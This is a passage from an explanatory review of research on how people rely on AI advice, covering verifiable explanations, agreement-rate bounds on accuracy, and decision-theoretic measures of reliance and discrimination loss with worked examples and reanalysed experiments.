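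Their main example is a maze. The AI predicts whether there is a way through and highlights a path as its explanation. A person can trace the path in seconds and only needs to solve the maze if the path fails. Without the path, they would have to trust the AI blindly or solve the maze themselves. The pair can therefore do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Many hard computational problems are also like this, since finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick. In the maze, though, the check can only confirm that there is a way through, because a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.

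A small change to the task can make the same explanation much less useful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person has to decide which is closest. Fok and Weld predict that showing a path to the AI's chosen exit would help very little, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. Showing the shortest path to each exit would let the person compare the lengths.

Most AI explanations describe what influenced the AI, which often does little to help people check its answer. In one of Fok and Weld's illustrations, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlighted words fit the label, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer and lead people to reject it. On some tasks, no explanation could show for certain whether the answer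 is right. Whether a defendant will commit another crime depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, so even the best-informed judge will sometimes reach a wrong answer by following good advice.

Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanations allowed people to verify the answer, and people and AI together always did better than either alone. In the other 24, people and AI together did better than either alone only three times, and in those three cases they also did so without explanations. The pattern fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. Four of the five results where people could verify the answer also came from question-answering tasks, so the type of task may account for some of the difference.

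Even when an answer can be checked, an explanation may not help people check it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge whether an AI's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students judged 83.6% of them correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's reasoning. The difference is four judgements out of 152, which is little evidence that the reasoning did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. In the study's larger tests, which used other AI models as judges, models that answered more accurately tended to make errors that were harder to catch.

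In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about science. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI. Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, but they made different kinds of mistakes. The reported averages imply that people accepted about 26% of the wrong facts when they had the article, 19% when they had the paragraphs and 60% when they had the explanation.

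Under outcome grading, the group with explanations over-relied on the AI far more than the others. But these participants could not open the article, and the instructions told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer it was given, right or wrong. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to accept answers the second AI endorsed, so under strategy grading much of the fault lies with the explanations.

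## What does the rate of following an AI say about accuracy?

Explanations and new displays often make people agree with an AI more. Whether this improves their decisions depends on which recommendations they accept. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out how accurate people can be at each agreement rate. Their analysis assumes questions with two possible answers and a concurrent protocol, so it does not use initial judgements. They call the agreement rate "adherence" and a decision that goes against the AI an "override".

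### Ten decisions

Suppose an AI makes ten recommendations and seven are right. A person follows seven of the ten and overrides the other three. Each question has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, and overriding a right one gives the wrong answer. The person's score therefore depends on how many of the three overridden recommendations were wrong.

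| Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 |

All four people follow a 70%-accurate AI 70% of the time, but their accuracy ranges from 40% to 100%.

### The attainable range

The same reasoning works for any agreement rate. To get the highest possible score, a person should use their overrides on the AI's mistakes. If they override too rarely, some mistakes remain. If they override more often than the AI is wrong, they have to reject some right advice. In both cases, each percentage point between the agreement rate and the AI's accuracy costs one point:

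highest accuracy = 100% − |AI accuracy − agreement rate|

The lowest score comes from using the overrides on right recommendations. Each one then takes a point off the AI's own accuracy, until no right recommendations are left and any further overrides have to correct mistakes. This gives:

lowest accuracy = |AI accuracy + agreement rate − 100%|

With a 70%-accurate AI, someone who agrees 20% of the time can score between 10% and 50%, and someone who agrees 90% of the time can score between 60% and 80%. Someone who always agrees scores 70%, the same as the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues plot accuracy against agreement rate. The attainable scores form a tilted rectangle, which becomes thinner as the AI improves. If the AI is always right, the rectangle shrinks to a line, and a person's accuracy equals their agreement rate.

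The diagram also shows when a person has no chance of beating the AI. To do better than the AI, they must override more wrong recommendations than right ones. A 70%-accurate AI makes mistakes in 30% of cases, so anyone who overrides it in 60% of cases or more cannot meet this condition. In general, beating the AI is possible only if:

agreement rate > 2 × AI accuracy − 100%

The threshold is 40% for a 70%-accurate AI, 60% for an 80%-accurate one, as in the 100-image example, and 80% for a 90%-accurate one. In that example, someone who ignores the advice agrees with the AI on exactly 60 images, so they could not have been more accurate than the AI.

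### People who cannot tell good advice from bad

Some people may be unable to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They will then accept both kinds equally often, and their expected accuracy is:

expected accuracy = agreement rate × AI accuracy + (100% − agreement rate) × (100% − AI accuracy)

With a 70%-accurate AI and a 70% agreement rate, people without any discernment would be right 58% of the time on average, 49% from accepting right advice and 9% from overriding wrong advice. On the diagram, the formula gives a straight line that cuts the rectangle in half. If the AI is right more than half the time, the line rises until 100% agreement, where it reaches the AI's accuracy. People without any discernment therefore do best, on average, by always following such an AI.

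*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), written in the late 1980s, describes a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. The person accepts half of the aid's advice at random. After rejecting advice, they have less time to solve the problem themselves and are right only 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 55%, lower than the 60% they would achieve by ignoring the aid. If they could accept 70% of its right advice and only 30% of its wrong advice, their accuracy would rise to 66%.

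The straight line shows average accuracy, so a person can still beat the AI by luck in a short experiment. In the ten-decision example, someone who picks their three overrides at random has an 18.3% chance of scoring above 70%. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that over 100 decisions, with a 60%-accurate AI and a 95% agreement rate, the chance of beating the AI is still about 31%. Apparent complementary performance may therefore involve no discernment.

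### Better scores through compliance

Because the line slopes upwards, following a fairly accurate AI more often tends to raise people's scores, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two invented explanations for a 70%-accurate AI. Without an explanation, people agree with the AI half the time, at random, and score 50%. The first explanation lowers their agreement rate to 30% and the second raises it to 90%, but both raise accuracy to 60%. People given the first accept only correct recommendations, while people given the second override only correct ones, which is the worst way to choose overrides. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

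In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, accuracy rose largely because people agreed with the AI more often. People who saw only the AI's overall verdict agreed with it 64.9% of the time and were 61.8% accurate. Those who also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and specifications, with explanations, agreed 74.1% of the time and were 66.9% accurate. With a 75%-accurate AI, each extra point of agreement should add half a point of accuracy even if people choose at random which advice to follow. The 9.2-point rise in agreement therefore accounts for about 4.6 of the 5.1 points gained. Participants with the fuller display accepted more of the AI's right advice and more of its wrong advice.

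More agreement doesn't always raise accuracy. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to decide on 12 loan applications with an AI that was right on eight. When the AI showed the predicted financial outcome of each choice, people accepted 70.9% of its wrong advice, up from 62.0% without it. Acceptance of right advice rose by only about four points. The AI gave right advice twice as often as wrong advice, so the two changes roughly cancelled out, and accuracy stayed at about 66%. The sample was small, and the rise in acceptance of wrong advice was not statistically significant. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance, largely on wrong predictions, and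 accuracy changed little.

### Rereading a published experiment

Many papers report the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and people's final accuracy, but not how often people overrode right and wrong advice. When there are only two possible answers, the missing figures follow from the other three:

wrong advice overridden = (100% − agreement rate + final accuracy − AI accuracy) / 2

The AI's advice must have been right in the rest of the overrides. For the person in the 100-image example, the formula gives (12 + 81 − 80) / 2, or 6.5 images, which matches the earlier count.

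Schoeffer and colleagues applied this approach to an experiment from *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021). Liu and colleagues compared static explanations with interactive ones, which let people engage more actively with the AI's assistance. They concluded that interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful but did little to improve performance and might reinforce people's biases. The table covers one of the original study's three tasks, on cases similar to the AI's training data. Schoeffer and colleagues estimated the AI's accuracy at 67.4%.

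| | Static explanations | Interactive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85.9% | 87.9% |
| Final accuracy | 61.5% | 60.7% |
| Wrong advice overridden, share of all decisions | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Right advice overridden, share of all decisions | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Expected accuracy without discernment | 62.5% | 63.2% |

Both groups did slightly worse than they would be expected to do by choosing overrides at random. Of all the AI's recommendations, 33% were wrong, but only 29% of those that people overrode were wrong with static explanations, and 22% with interactive explanations. These gaps are small and depend on an estimate of the AI's accuracy, so they are weak evidence that people chose worse than chance. Still, there is no sign that either type of explanation helped people find the AI's mistakes.

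### Scoring the quality of reliance

To compare people with different agreement rates, Schoeffer and colleagues define a measure of reliance quality, *Q*, as a person's position within the attainable range:

Q = (final accuracy − lowest accuracy) / (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy)

*Q* is 1 when the person did as well as their agreement rate allowed, and 0 when they did as badly as it allowed. The next table shows *Q* for the 100-image example.

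| | Ignores the advice | Ideal policy | Person in the example | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 60% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| Attainable accuracy | 40–80% | 64–96% | 68–92% | 80% |
| Expected without discernment | 56% | 70.4% | 72.8% | 80% |
| Expected accuracy | 70% | 88% | 81% | 80% |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 | undefined |

The person in the example scores about eight points more than the straight line predicts for someone without discernment. About half of that advantage comes from their own knowledge of the images. The line describes people who override recommendations at random, including ones they would have agreed with. If the person kept the 60 shared answers and followed the AI on a random 28 of the 40 disagreements, they would get 77 right. Choosing well between their own answer and the AI's adds only four more correct answers.

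The ideal policy and someone who ignores the advice also get the same *Q* score, although the ideal policy gets 18 more answers right. *Q* measures performance only relative to others with the same agreement rate, so choosing a poor rate doesn't lower the score.

The AI's accuracy determines both ends of the attainable range, although Schoeffer and colleagues say that *Q* does not depend on that accuracy and is therefore suitable for comparing studies. People who override at random have no discernment, but their expected *Q* still varies with the AI's accuracy. If they agree with the AI at least as often as it is correct, their expected *Q* is 0.4 with a 60%-accurate AI and 0.1 with a 90%-accurate one.

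The agreement rate has a similar effect. In an earlier conference paper, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues point out that people who decide at random whether to follow a 70%-accurate AI have a *Q* of 0.7 if they agree with it 30% of the time and 0.3 if they agree 70% of the time. In the car experiment, *Q* falls from 0.44 with the simplest display to 0.36 with the fullest, but the expected *Q* for random choices falls by about the same amount, from 0.35 to 0.26, so the drop may not mean that people became worse at using the advice. Signal detection theory is another way to separate people's willingness to follow advice from their ability to judge it.

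### Is there a right agreement rate?

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as an agreement rate above the AI's accuracy, and under-reliance as a rate below it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) also lists an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as one possible sign of excessive reliance. Anyone who agrees with an AI more often than it is right must be accepting some wrong advice. But a rate equal to the AI's accuracy is sure to be best only for someone who can identify every mistake.

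In the 100-image example, the ideal policy follows an 80%-accurate AI 84% of the time, which counts as over-reliance under this definition. Lowering the rate to 80% would require overriding four more recommendations. Doing so on blurred images, where the AI is usually right in a disagreement, would lose three right answers on average. Someone with no discernment should follow the AI every time, which would count as even greater over-reliance.

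Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment over-relied on the AI, because they followed it far more often than the "optimal" 67.4%. Yet most of the recommendations the participants overrode were right, so they would have scored higher by following the AI every time. Advising them to override more often would probably have lowered their scores further, unless the advice also helped them find the AI's mistakes.

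Another of the reinterpreted experiments, which Schoeffer and two colleagues published in 2024, shows that people's accuracy can fall as their rate of agreement with the AI moves towards the supposed optimum. The AI was right 57.1% of the time. Without explanations, people agreed with it 59.6% of the time and were 59.5% accurate. When explanations highlighted gendered features, the agreement rate fell to 56.5%, which was closer to the AI's accuracy, but people's accuracy fell to 58.0%.

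Psychologists call a similar mistake *probability matching*, in which people choose an option as often as it tends to be right instead of always choosing the likelier one. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe a version in which people who disagree with an automated aid defer to it at a rate equal to its reliability. If the person in the example did this, following the AI on a random 80% of the 40 disagreements, they would get 78 images right on average, two fewer than if they always followed it.

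The best agreement rate can also be lower than the AI's accuracy. Suppose an expert gets 95 of the 100 images right alone, and the AI is right on all five that the expert gets wrong. The expert and the 80%-accurate AI then agree on 75 images. If nothing in the image helps the expert tell who is right when they disagree, the expert should ignore the AI, even though a 75% agreement rate would count as under-reliance.

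## How does decision theory define appropriate reliance?

How often a person should follow an AI depends on their own skill, since an expert may do best to ignore an AI that a weaker judge should always follow. Guo and colleagues therefore define appropriate reliance as how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would follow the AI. They measure a person's mistakes by how much they reduce the payoff.

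### A benchmark from research on charts

Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman first developed this approach with Michalis Mamakos in a 2023 paper on charts, *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*. In one example, a person decides each day whether to salt a car park. The person loses 100 points for leaving it unsalted when it freezes, and 10 points for salting it when it doesn't. It freezes on about 8% of days.

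Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which loses 7.96 points a day on average. Suppose a chart shows how uncertain each day's forecast is, which lets the person distinguish four kinds of day, with freezing chances of about 0.6%, 5%, 11% and 16%. The best policy is then to salt only on the two riskiest kinds, and the average loss falls to 5.69 points a day. The chart is worth the difference, 2.27 points a day. A chart of the expected temperature alone would be worth nothing in this example, because the expected temperature is the same every day.

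The *rational baseline* is the best expected payoff without the chart, and the *rational benchmark* is the best expected payoff with it. Researchers need both because people can score well without using the chart. In an earlier experiment on catching buses, researchers reported that about 80% of decisions made with one type of chart earned more than 90% of the optimal payoff. But someone who never looked at the chart and always went to the bus stop at the single best time would have earned 90% to 96% of the optimal payoff, depending on the scenario.

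### Choosing between two recommenders

To apply this approach to AI advice, Guo and colleagues treat the person's initial judgement and the AI's recommendation as answers from two recommenders. A decision-maker sees both answers and chooses which to submit. In most experiments, the same person is both the human recommender and the decision-maker, but separating the two roles lets researchers assess the choice separately from the quality of the initial judgement.

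| | Original task | Choice between recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| State | True answer | True answer, initial judgement and AI's recommendation |
| Signal | The case and the AI's recommendation | The case, the initial judgement and the AI's recommendation |
| Action | Give any available answer | Choose the human's answer or the AI's |
| Payoff | Score of the answer given | Score of the chosen recommender's answer |

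When the two recommenders agree, choosing between them does not affect the payoff. The reliance level, or switch fraction, is therefore the share of cases of disagreement in which the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer. The benchmark is limited to the two recommended answers, and real people can sometimes beat it partly because they can give a third.

The ideal decision-maker knows how often each recommender is right for every kind of signal, but not who is right in a particular case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this as knowing the full joint distribution of signals and states. No real participant knows that much. The ideal decision-maker is a standard for measuring how much people could gain from the information in front of them, and using it doesn't require assuming that they think this way.

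### What the pair could gain

The rational baseline is the expected payoff of choosing one recommender and following them every time. The rational benchmark is the expected payoff of choosing again for each case, after seeing the signal:

rational baseline = the larger of E[payoff of human's answer] and E[payoff of AI's answer]

rational benchmark = E[the larger of E[payoff of human's answer | signal] and E[payoff of AI's answer | signal]]

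Here, E[ ] means the expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". The benchmark can never be lower than the baseline, because a decision-maker who chooses case by case could always decide to follow the same recommender throughout. The difference is what the ideal decision-maker gains from having both recommenders instead of only the better one:

value of complementation = rational benchmark − rational baseline

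In the 100-image example, the person alone would get 70 right and the AI alone would get 80, so the baseline is 80. The ideal policy follows the AI on the 24 blurred images where the two disagree, keeps the person's answer on the 16 clear ones, and gets 88 right overall. The value of complementation is therefore 8.

Guo and colleagues define the *appropriate reliance level* as the reliance level of the ideal decision-maker. A person over-relies if their level is higher and under-relies if it is lower. In the example, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 24 of the 40 disagreements, or 60%. The person follows it in 28, or 70%, so they over-rely.

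Unlike the outcome-based definitions, these describe a whole set of decisions, so a single decision can't be an instance of over-reliance or under-reliance.

### Dividing the loss in two

The person in the example gets 81 images right, seven fewer than the ideal decision-maker. To find out how much of this gap comes from following the AI too often, Guo and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who understands the signals perfectly but has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. They call this decision-maker's expected payoff the mis-reliant rational benchmark. A plainer name is the *constrained benchmark*:

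constrained benchmark = highest expected payoff of any policy with the person's reliance level

To find this policy, the constrained decision-maker works out the AI's expected advantage in each disagreement:

AI's expected advantage = E[payoff of AI's answer | signal] − E[payoff of human's answer | signal]

They then follow the AI on the required number of cases, choosing those where this advantage is largest. No other selection has a higher expected payoff. If a policy followed the AI on one case and rejected it on another where the AI's advantage was larger, swapping the two choices would raise the expected payoff without changing the reliance level.

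In the example, the AI is right on 87.5% of blurred disagreements and the person on 12.5%, so the AI's expected advantage is 0.75 points. On clear images it is 0.25 − 0.75, or −0.5 points. The constrained decision-maker has to follow the AI 28 times, so they do so on all 24 blurred images and any four clear ones. They get 21 of the blurred images right. On the clear images, they can expect to get one of the four right where they follow the AI, and nine of the other 12. With the 55 shared right answers, their expected score is 86.

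The two losses follow from this score:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − constrained benchmark) / value of complementation

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − observed payoff) / value of complementation

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | larger of 70 and 80 | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | 55 + 21 + 12 | 88 |
| Value of complementation | 88 − 80 | 8 |
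| Appropriate reliance level | 24 / 40 | 60% |
| Observed reliance level | 28 / 40 | 70% |
| Constrained benchmark | 55 + 21 + 1 + 9 | 86 |
| Observed payoff | 55 + 18 + 8 | 81 |
| Reliance loss | (88 − 86) / 8 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination loss | (86 − 81) / 8 | 0.625 |
| Share of possible gain achieved | (81 − 80) / 8 | 0.125 |

The last three figures always add up to 1. Using both recommenders could have earned eight more points than using the AI alone. The person earned one of those points, lost two by following the AI too often and lost five by following it on the wrong images. The person missed 14 right answers in the disagreements, including these seven, but no one with only this information could have got the other seven.

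The person loses points by following the AI on eight clear images, where they should have kept their own answer, and by rejecting it on four blurred ones, where they should have followed it. Four of the clear-image mistakes can be paired with the four blurred-image mistakes, because correcting both mistakes in a pair would leave the reliance level unchanged. The person loses 0.75 points on the blurred image and 0.5 on the clear one in each pair, for a total of five points across the four pairs, which is the discrimination loss before dividing by eight. The mistakes on the other four clear images are the excess reliance, and the person loses half a point on each.

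The next table applies the same formulas to other people who make the same initial judgements.

| | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Share of gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 70 | 2.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it in a random 60% of disagreements | 60% | 76 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Person in the example | 70% | 81 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
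| Ideal decision-maker | 60% | 88 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who follows the AI at the appropriate level, but in randomly chosen cases, does worse than someone who always follows it. People who never or always follow the AI have no discrimination loss, even if they can't tell good advice from bad, because there is only one way to follow it in none of the cases or in all of them.

The earlier framework for charts also divided loss into two parts. *Belief loss* came from failing to tell different charts apart, and *optimisation loss* came from failing to choose the best action given what one had noticed. Under that division, the person's whole seven-point loss would be belief loss, because neither following the AI nor rejecting its advice is a bad choice on average. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 70% of the cases in which the person follows it, and the person is right in 54% of the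 cases in which they don't. Dividing the loss by reliance level shows that the person also follows the AI too often.

Organisations that divide cases between software and staff face a similar ranking problem. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) studied how to assign cases when people can handle only a limited share, as in content moderation. They proved that the best policy sends people the cases where the software's expected error exceeds the human's by the most. The limit is a maximum, so the policy never sends a person a case that the software is likely to handle better. The constrained decision-maker, by contrast, has to match the person's reliance level exactly, even when this means making some poor choices.

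### Why the loss is in payoff

Guo and colleagues argue against measuring how far a person's reliance level is from the appropriate one (a gap of ten percentage points in the example). They give an extreme case. Suppose that when the person and the AI disagree, each is right half the time whatever the image shows. Every reliance level then earns the same payoff, so someone who follows the AI in 90% of disagreements does as well as someone who follows it in 10%, although their levels are 80 points apart.

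Reliance levels equally far from the appropriate one can also reduce the score by different amounts. In the 100-image example, the best possible score at a reliance level of 70% is 86, two points below the benchmark. At 50%, the constrained decision-maker would have to reject the AI on four blurred images and would score 85, three points below. Both levels are ten percentage points from the appropriate one, but under-reliance loses more points because rejecting the AI on a blurred image lowers the score more than accepting it on a clear one.

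Dividing the two losses by the value of complementation puts them on a common scale, but the ratios are undefined when that value is zero. This happens when neither recommender has useful information, because having both then adds nothing. If the value is tiny, a trivial mistake can produce a very large ratio. Researchers therefore need to report the payoffs alongside the ratios.

### When some mistakes cost more

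Measuring in payoff also accounts for which mistakes matter most. In the car-park example, failing to salt on a freezing day costs ten times as much as salting unnecessarily. If *p* is the chance of freezing, the expected cost is 100*p* without salt and 10(1 − *p*) with it. The person should salt whenever *p* is above one in 11, or about 9% (the paper gives 10%), even when it probably won't freeze.

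Changing the payoffs can change the appropriate reliance level. In the 100-image example, every wrong answer so far earned zero points. Suppose that answering "no" when the truth is "yes" now loses three points, as it might if the images were medical scans and "yes" meant disease. All other payoffs stay the same. Suppose also that in half of the disagreements of each type the AI says "yes" and the person says "no", with the reverse in the other half, and that the AI and the person are each right as often as before.

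| Disagreement | Cases | Expected payoff of AI's answer | Expected payoff of human's answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, AI says "yes" | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | AI |
| Clear, AI says "no" | 8 | −2 | 0.75 | Human |
| Blurred, AI says "yes" | 12 | 0.875 | −2.5 | AI |
| Blurred, AI says "no" | 12 | 0.5 | 0.125 | AI |

The ideal decision-maker now also follows the AI on eight of the clear images. The AI's "yes" on a clear image is probably wrong, but a one-in-four chance of missing a correct "yes" is too high to accept. The appropriate reliance level rises from 24 out of 40 to 32 out of 40, or 80%.

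The person in the example still follows the AI in 70% of disagreements, so they now under-rely on it even though their answers are the same as before. If they respond the same way to the AI's "yes" and "no" answers, their reliance loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.05, and their discrimination loss rises from 0.625 to about 0.84. Most of the new loss comes from four clear images on which they switch from "yes" to "no" because the AI answers "no".

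Effort can change the appropriate level too. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the problem alone, and solving it takes effort. The best policy is to accept the recommendation if:

probability that AI is right > probability that person is right − (cost of effort / payoff difference between a right and a wrong decision)

Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer none, and solving the problem takes effort worth 0.1 points. A person with a 75% chance of being right should then follow an AI with a 70% chance, without solving the problem. A researcher who scored only the final answers would call this over-reliance, even though it was the better choice once effort is counted. This applies mainly to concurrent protocols, because in a sequential protocol people have already done most of the work by the time they see the advice.

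### Reducing each loss

Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for the two losses. For reliance loss, they suggest showing people the AI's track record. For discrimination loss, they suggest clearer information about each case or stronger incentives. Discrimination loss can also arise because people misjudge how likely they are to be right, in which case Guo and colleagues suggest telling them how well people usually do at the task.

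Explanations of the AI's recommendation would not help the ideal decision-maker, because they are calculated from the case and the recommendation, which it already has and fully understands. An explanation may still help real people if it draws their attention to something they would have missed. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people learn when the AI tends to be right.

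The same four researchers later tested an explanation of this kind in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with advice from one of two AIs. They disguised two of the six facts about each house so that participants would struggle to use them. One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four undisguised ones, but the two were about equally accurate.

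A standard explanation listed how much each fact had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. A new version also highlighted the facts through which the AI added information missing from people's own estimates. Advice from the AI that used all six facts reduced people's average error by 6.94 percentage points with the highlights, 5.88 with the standard explanation and 5.96 with no explanation. Advice from the other AI, which had less information to add, reduced average error by 5.31 points with the highlights, below that AI's average of 5.96 across all three displays.

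These results support the idea that people benefit from knowing where an AI can add to their own knowledge. But the gain was about one percentage point, in an experiment designed to give one AI information that people lacked. Participants could also choose a price between their own estimate and the AI's, so the results don't directly show whether discrimination loss fell.

Another possible remedy is to let software decide, case by case, whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that the software must then have enough information about the person and the AI to identify the cases in which each is better. This may be impossible if the person uses information the software doesn't have, as a doctor might after caring for the same patient for years.

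### Treating one loss can affect the other

Guo and colleagues caution that a remedy aimed at one loss will probably affect the other, as the 100-image example shows. A general warning might make the person follow the AI less often on both types of image, in equal proportion, until they reach the appropriate level of 60%. Or the person might learn to be more careful with the AI's advice on clear images, and follow it on four of them instead of eight.

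| | Follows AI on blurred images | Follows AI on clear images | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 8 | 81 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| General warning | 17.1 | 6.9 | 79.4 | 0 | 1.07 |
| More care with clear images | 20 | 4 | 83 | 0 | 0.625 |

The general warning removes the reliance loss but lowers the score. When the person and the AI disagree and the person follows the AI, the AI is right about 70% of the time, so rejecting more of that advice indiscriminately does more harm than good. Learning to be careful with clear images raises the score by two points. The person has become better at choosing when to follow the AI, but their discrimination loss doesn't change, and the whole improvement appears as a lower reliance loss.

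The two losses show where payoff was lost, but they don't identify the mental error that caused it. A high reliance loss doesn't prove that someone has misjudged the AI's overall accuracy, and correcting their estimate of that accuracy won't necessarily recover the lost payoff.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, try to explain what causes the losses. In their model, a person combines their own evidence with the AI's instead of choosing between two answers. They link reliance loss to trust, meaning how much weight the person gives the AI's evidence, and discrimination loss to whether the person realises that some of this evidence is the same as their own. Someone who doesn't realise this counts the shared evidence twice.

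In this model, too little trust in the AI can compensate for counting shared evidence twice. Suppose a person has ten equally informative pieces of evidence and the AI has five, four of which the person already has. If the person treats all five as new and trusts the AI fully, they will be slightly less accurate than they would be alone. If they give the AI's evidence only a third of full weight, they will make the same decisions as an ideal reasoner who allowed for the overlap. Persuading them to trust the AI fully would make their decisions worse, unless they also learned about the overlap.

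Kong and colleagues also applied the model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. People gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. In a simulation, correcting their trust raised accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but hardly at all with Llama. The people and the AIs shared too little evidence for the researchers to estimate precisely how well people avoided double counting it.

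## What did the decision-theoretic measures show about earlier experiments?

Guo and colleagues used their measures to reanalyse data from three earlier experiments. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. In one task from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked people to predict whether offenders would be rearrested. All three experiments recruited online workers. The AI systems they used are now long out of date, so the accuracy figures don't apply to current AI.

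| | Hotel reviews | LSAT questions | Re-arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 per group | about 100 per group | 531 in two groups |
| Cases with AI advice, per person | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| AI accuracy | 87% | 65% | about 66% |
| Accuracy of people alone | 51.1% | 67% in a pilot study | about the same as with AI |
| Accuracy of people with AI | 61.9% to 74.6% | above people alone and AI alone | 57.4% and 57.6% |

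To calculate reliance loss (from following the AI too often or too rarely) and discrimination loss (from following it on the wrong cases), Guo and colleagues needed to know what each person would have answered without the AI. Only one group in the re-arrest experiment gave an initial judgement before seeing the advice. Elsewhere, the researchers had to treat the initial judgement as a random draw from the answers people tend to give to the same case.

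Their main charts also use an optimistic estimate of the rational benchmark, in which the ideal decision-maker effectively knows in hindsight whose answer was right. They repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had invented the other half. They trained a simple AI on 80% of the reviews and tested it on the remaining 320. Each participant judged whether 20 of those 320 were genuine and earned a bonus for every right answer.

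| What participants saw with each review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap shading the ten most influential words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan concluded that people did better, but acted somewhat less independently, when the AI had more influence on them. They also found that a heatmap could raise accuracy almost as much as telling people how accurate the AI was. They measured trust by how often people agreed with the AI, which was 78.7% of the time with the heatmap and 73.4% even when the software shaded ten words at random.

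The reanalysis compared these scores with what people could have achieved. In every group, people did worse than the AI would have done alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* had already reported this. Guo and colleagues added that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from having people's judgements as well as the AI's. They concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

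A rough calculation shows why. The AI was wrong about 13% of the reviews. If people were as accurate on those reviews as on the rest, they would have got about half of them right. Someone who always knew when the AI was wrong, and used the human answer only then, would have scored about 94%, seven points more than the AI. Someone without that knowledge would have done best by copying the AI every time. This part of the reanalysis is more convincing because the benchmark overstates the possible gain, and even the overstated gain was small.

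If people in the heatmap group also kept every answer they shared with the AI, they followed it in about 57% of disagreements. At that reliance level, they could have scored at most about 79%, eight points below the AI alone, however well they chose when to follow it. By this rough estimate, they lost about 15 of the 21 points between their actual score and 94% by following the AI too rarely, and about six by following it on the wrong reviews.

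Guo and colleagues also compared the heatmap with the statement of accuracy. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but discrimination loss was lower among people who were told the AI's accuracy. The researchers suggest that this information helped people tell when the AI was more likely to be right than they were.

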